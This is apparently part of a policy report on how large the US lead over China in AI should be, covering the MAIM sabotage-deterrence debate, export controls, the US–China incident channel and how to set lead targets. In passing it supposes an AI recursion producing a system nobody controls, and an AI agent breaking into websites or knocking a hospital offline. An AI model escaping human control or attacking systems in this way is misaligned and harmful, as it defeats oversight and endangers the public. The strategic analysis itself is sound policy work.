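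The paper argues that if only one country had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would be in danger. That country could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even overcome nuclear deterrence, and others could not rely on its promise to use that power peacefully. The most likely route to superintelligence is what the paper calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. This could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or produce an AI that nobody controls.

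Rivals would also be able to sabotage an AI project, because large data centres are hard to put underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. Threatened states would therefore do so if a project came too close to superintelligence. They might begin by secretly spoiling training runs and, if that failed, physically attack the data centres. The threat alone could persuade everyone to hold back. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

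If rivals would sabotage a country that gets too far ahead, a lead can be too long as well as too short. But the upper limit is hard to state in months, because rivals would react to what the leader does. A country two months ahead that fully automates its AI research could be in more danger of sabotage than a country 24 months ahead that doesn't.

Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could pull so far ahead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could make those months decisive. Whether they are right depends on how much automated research speeds itself up, which nobody has settled.

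Others doubt that states would carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND researchers who had earlier criticised the idea, says the threat is not credible because neither country could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They add that leaders might take the risk if they could see an intelligence explosion happening, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks on them as part of their job. This is good reason to expect covert sabotage, but much less reason to expect air strikes.

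RAND also argues that the threat of sabotage may not deter. A country loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, so that a country could avoid sabotage by using safer ones. This works if the safer methods still give the country most of what it wants. If only a recursion leads to superintelligence, RAND's objection still holds.

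Rivals also have to know what the leader is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence needs red lines that states can monitor and have clearly communicated. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes every AI race more dangerous, with or without MAIM, which may be true but doesn't show that MAIM would work. They also defend vague red lines, on the grounds that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a state might leave the grid alone simply because it doesn't want a war.

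Even a working deterrent might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly hard. States would then have only missiles to threaten with, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

A planner can treat covert sabotage, like theft, as a chance of losing some months of the lead. But a ruined training run only delays the leader's next model, and the hospitals could keep using the current one for their repairs.

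### The case for visible superiority

Others expect a large lead to make China more cooperative. Anthropic writes that safety talks have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage, and that a lead would help democracies get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. A rival with no hope of winning might prefer to bargain.

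Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2024, arguing that the United States could devote part of a healthy lead to safety and use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence. The United States would then, they say, have to intimidate China, or disarm and overthrow its government, without unacceptable harm. They also warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States.

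Past leads don't offer much support for Aschenbrenner. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. In May 2024, at the end of a 14-month American lead in AI, the longest since 2023, the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva and announced no agreement. No one has publicly reported that China sabotaged American AI during that lead. AI mattered less to both governments then, so the 14-month lead is weak evidence against either theory.

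A leader may also become less willing to make concessions. In September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that reluctance persisted, China would gain little by bargaining, however far behind it was.

### What export controls cost

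Export controls are the main way to lengthen the lead, so much of the downside of a longer lead comes from them. One possible drawback is a stronger Chinese chip industry. Anthropic plays this down, citing a forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. But Huawei's output could still grow over that year. If Nvidia's output tripled, for example, the forecast would mean that Huawei's rose by half. The figures also don't show whether China would be even further behind without the controls.

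Anthropic also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. The executive may be biased, because the company wants those chips, but the small number of H200 orders is consistent with the claim. The controls have therefore probably added less to that drive than their critics fear. However, Jeffrey Ding's concern is about the next decade, and one year of orders is weak evidence about that.

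Lost sales are easier to count, at least for one company. In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that new export limits on the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, would reduce its revenue by about $8 billion in one quarter. The loss to the United States is smaller, because only part of that revenue would have been profit, and when chips are scarce Nvidia can sell them to other customers. Chinese companies' reluctance to buy the H200 now also limits its sales, so attributing all the missing orders to the export rules would overstate the rules' cost.

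The effect on cooperation is the hardest to measure. The harm Ding expects from tighter controls would be greatest if "on-chip verification" became useful for governing AI. On-chip verification means building features into chips that let outsiders check how their owners use them. If both governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, inspectors could use these features to check Chinese data centres that run on American chips. But if the controls had pushed China to switch to Huawei's chips, inspectors would need Huawei to build the features in.

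So far, the US has pursued controls and talks with China at the same time. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed on the military use of AI. Tighter controls evidently don't rule out every agreement, though this one required little of either side.

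### The US–China dialogue

The talks grew out of Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. China's account, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, also included a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Beijing said it respected the American wording but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked the term.

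The two governments still had to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely case was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to focus on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, for instance if an AI system knocked a hospital offline in a cyberattack that nobody had intended.

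On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. A week later it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

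The channel would mainly help the hospitals respond faster. In the original example they needed nine months, including two to work out what the new model could do. If a prompt warning saved those two months, a seven-month lead would be just long enough. But a channel for incidents gives its first warning after something has gone wrong. To save the full two months, the governments would have to share the results of tests on new models, and so far they have discussed sharing only testing methods. Neither government is likely to warn the other about a capability it plans to use in an attack.

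### Three forms a target could take

The simplest target is a fixed number of months, such as 12. It is easy to remember, but whoever reports progress can choose a test that makes the lead look large or small. In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article. Nine days later, after government testers had examined K3's cyber skills, McGuire put the lead at six to eight months. Against a 12-month target, the United States was about 11 months short by the first estimate and four to six months short by the second. A company that wanted tighter controls could quote the first, and an official who wanted to claim progress could quote the second. People may also relax once the country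 reaches a fixed target, even if the hospitals haven't finished their repairs.

The government could instead set a separate number for each threat, for example nine months for hospitals and 18 for power grids. This matches how required leads arise. However, the people who know the response times often have a reason to overstate or understate them. A hospital association seeking money for new equipment might say that repairs take 18 months, while a chip company that wants fewer export controls might point to the hospitals that finished in three. Published counts of how many machines have the latest fixes would make both claims easier to check. A list of targets is also easy to misread and to inflate. Newspapers would probably quote the longest number as if every threat required it, and anyone who wanted a longer lead could add a slower task.

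The third form is a trigger, which prompts action when a measured lag falls below a response time. It resembles the critical intelligence parameters that the Pentagon uses for weapons. For the hospitals, officials would act whenever China's lag in cyber skills was shorter than the nine-month response time. The lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI measured in October would already have met that condition. Officials could then pay for more technicians, or order hospitals to disconnect machines that nobody can fix in time. If those steps cut the response time to six months, the condition would no longer be met, even though the lead had not changed. A fixed target of 12 months would not take the faster response into account.

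Officials who didn't want to act could avoid a trigger by claiming that the response takes only five months, or by choosing a test on which Chinese models do badly. China could delay it by keeping its best models private, which would hide how much the lag had shrunk. Chinese companies could also set it off by accident if they tuned their models to the test.

Random error causes false alarms too. If each monthly test had a 10 percent chance of setting off the trigger wrongly, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 72 percent. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut that to about 10 percent, but would delay the response to a real threat by a month. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the response is. A false alarm that makes hospitals install their updates early wastes some money and technicians' time, but under MAIM, a false alarm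 could lead one nuclear power to attack another's data centres.
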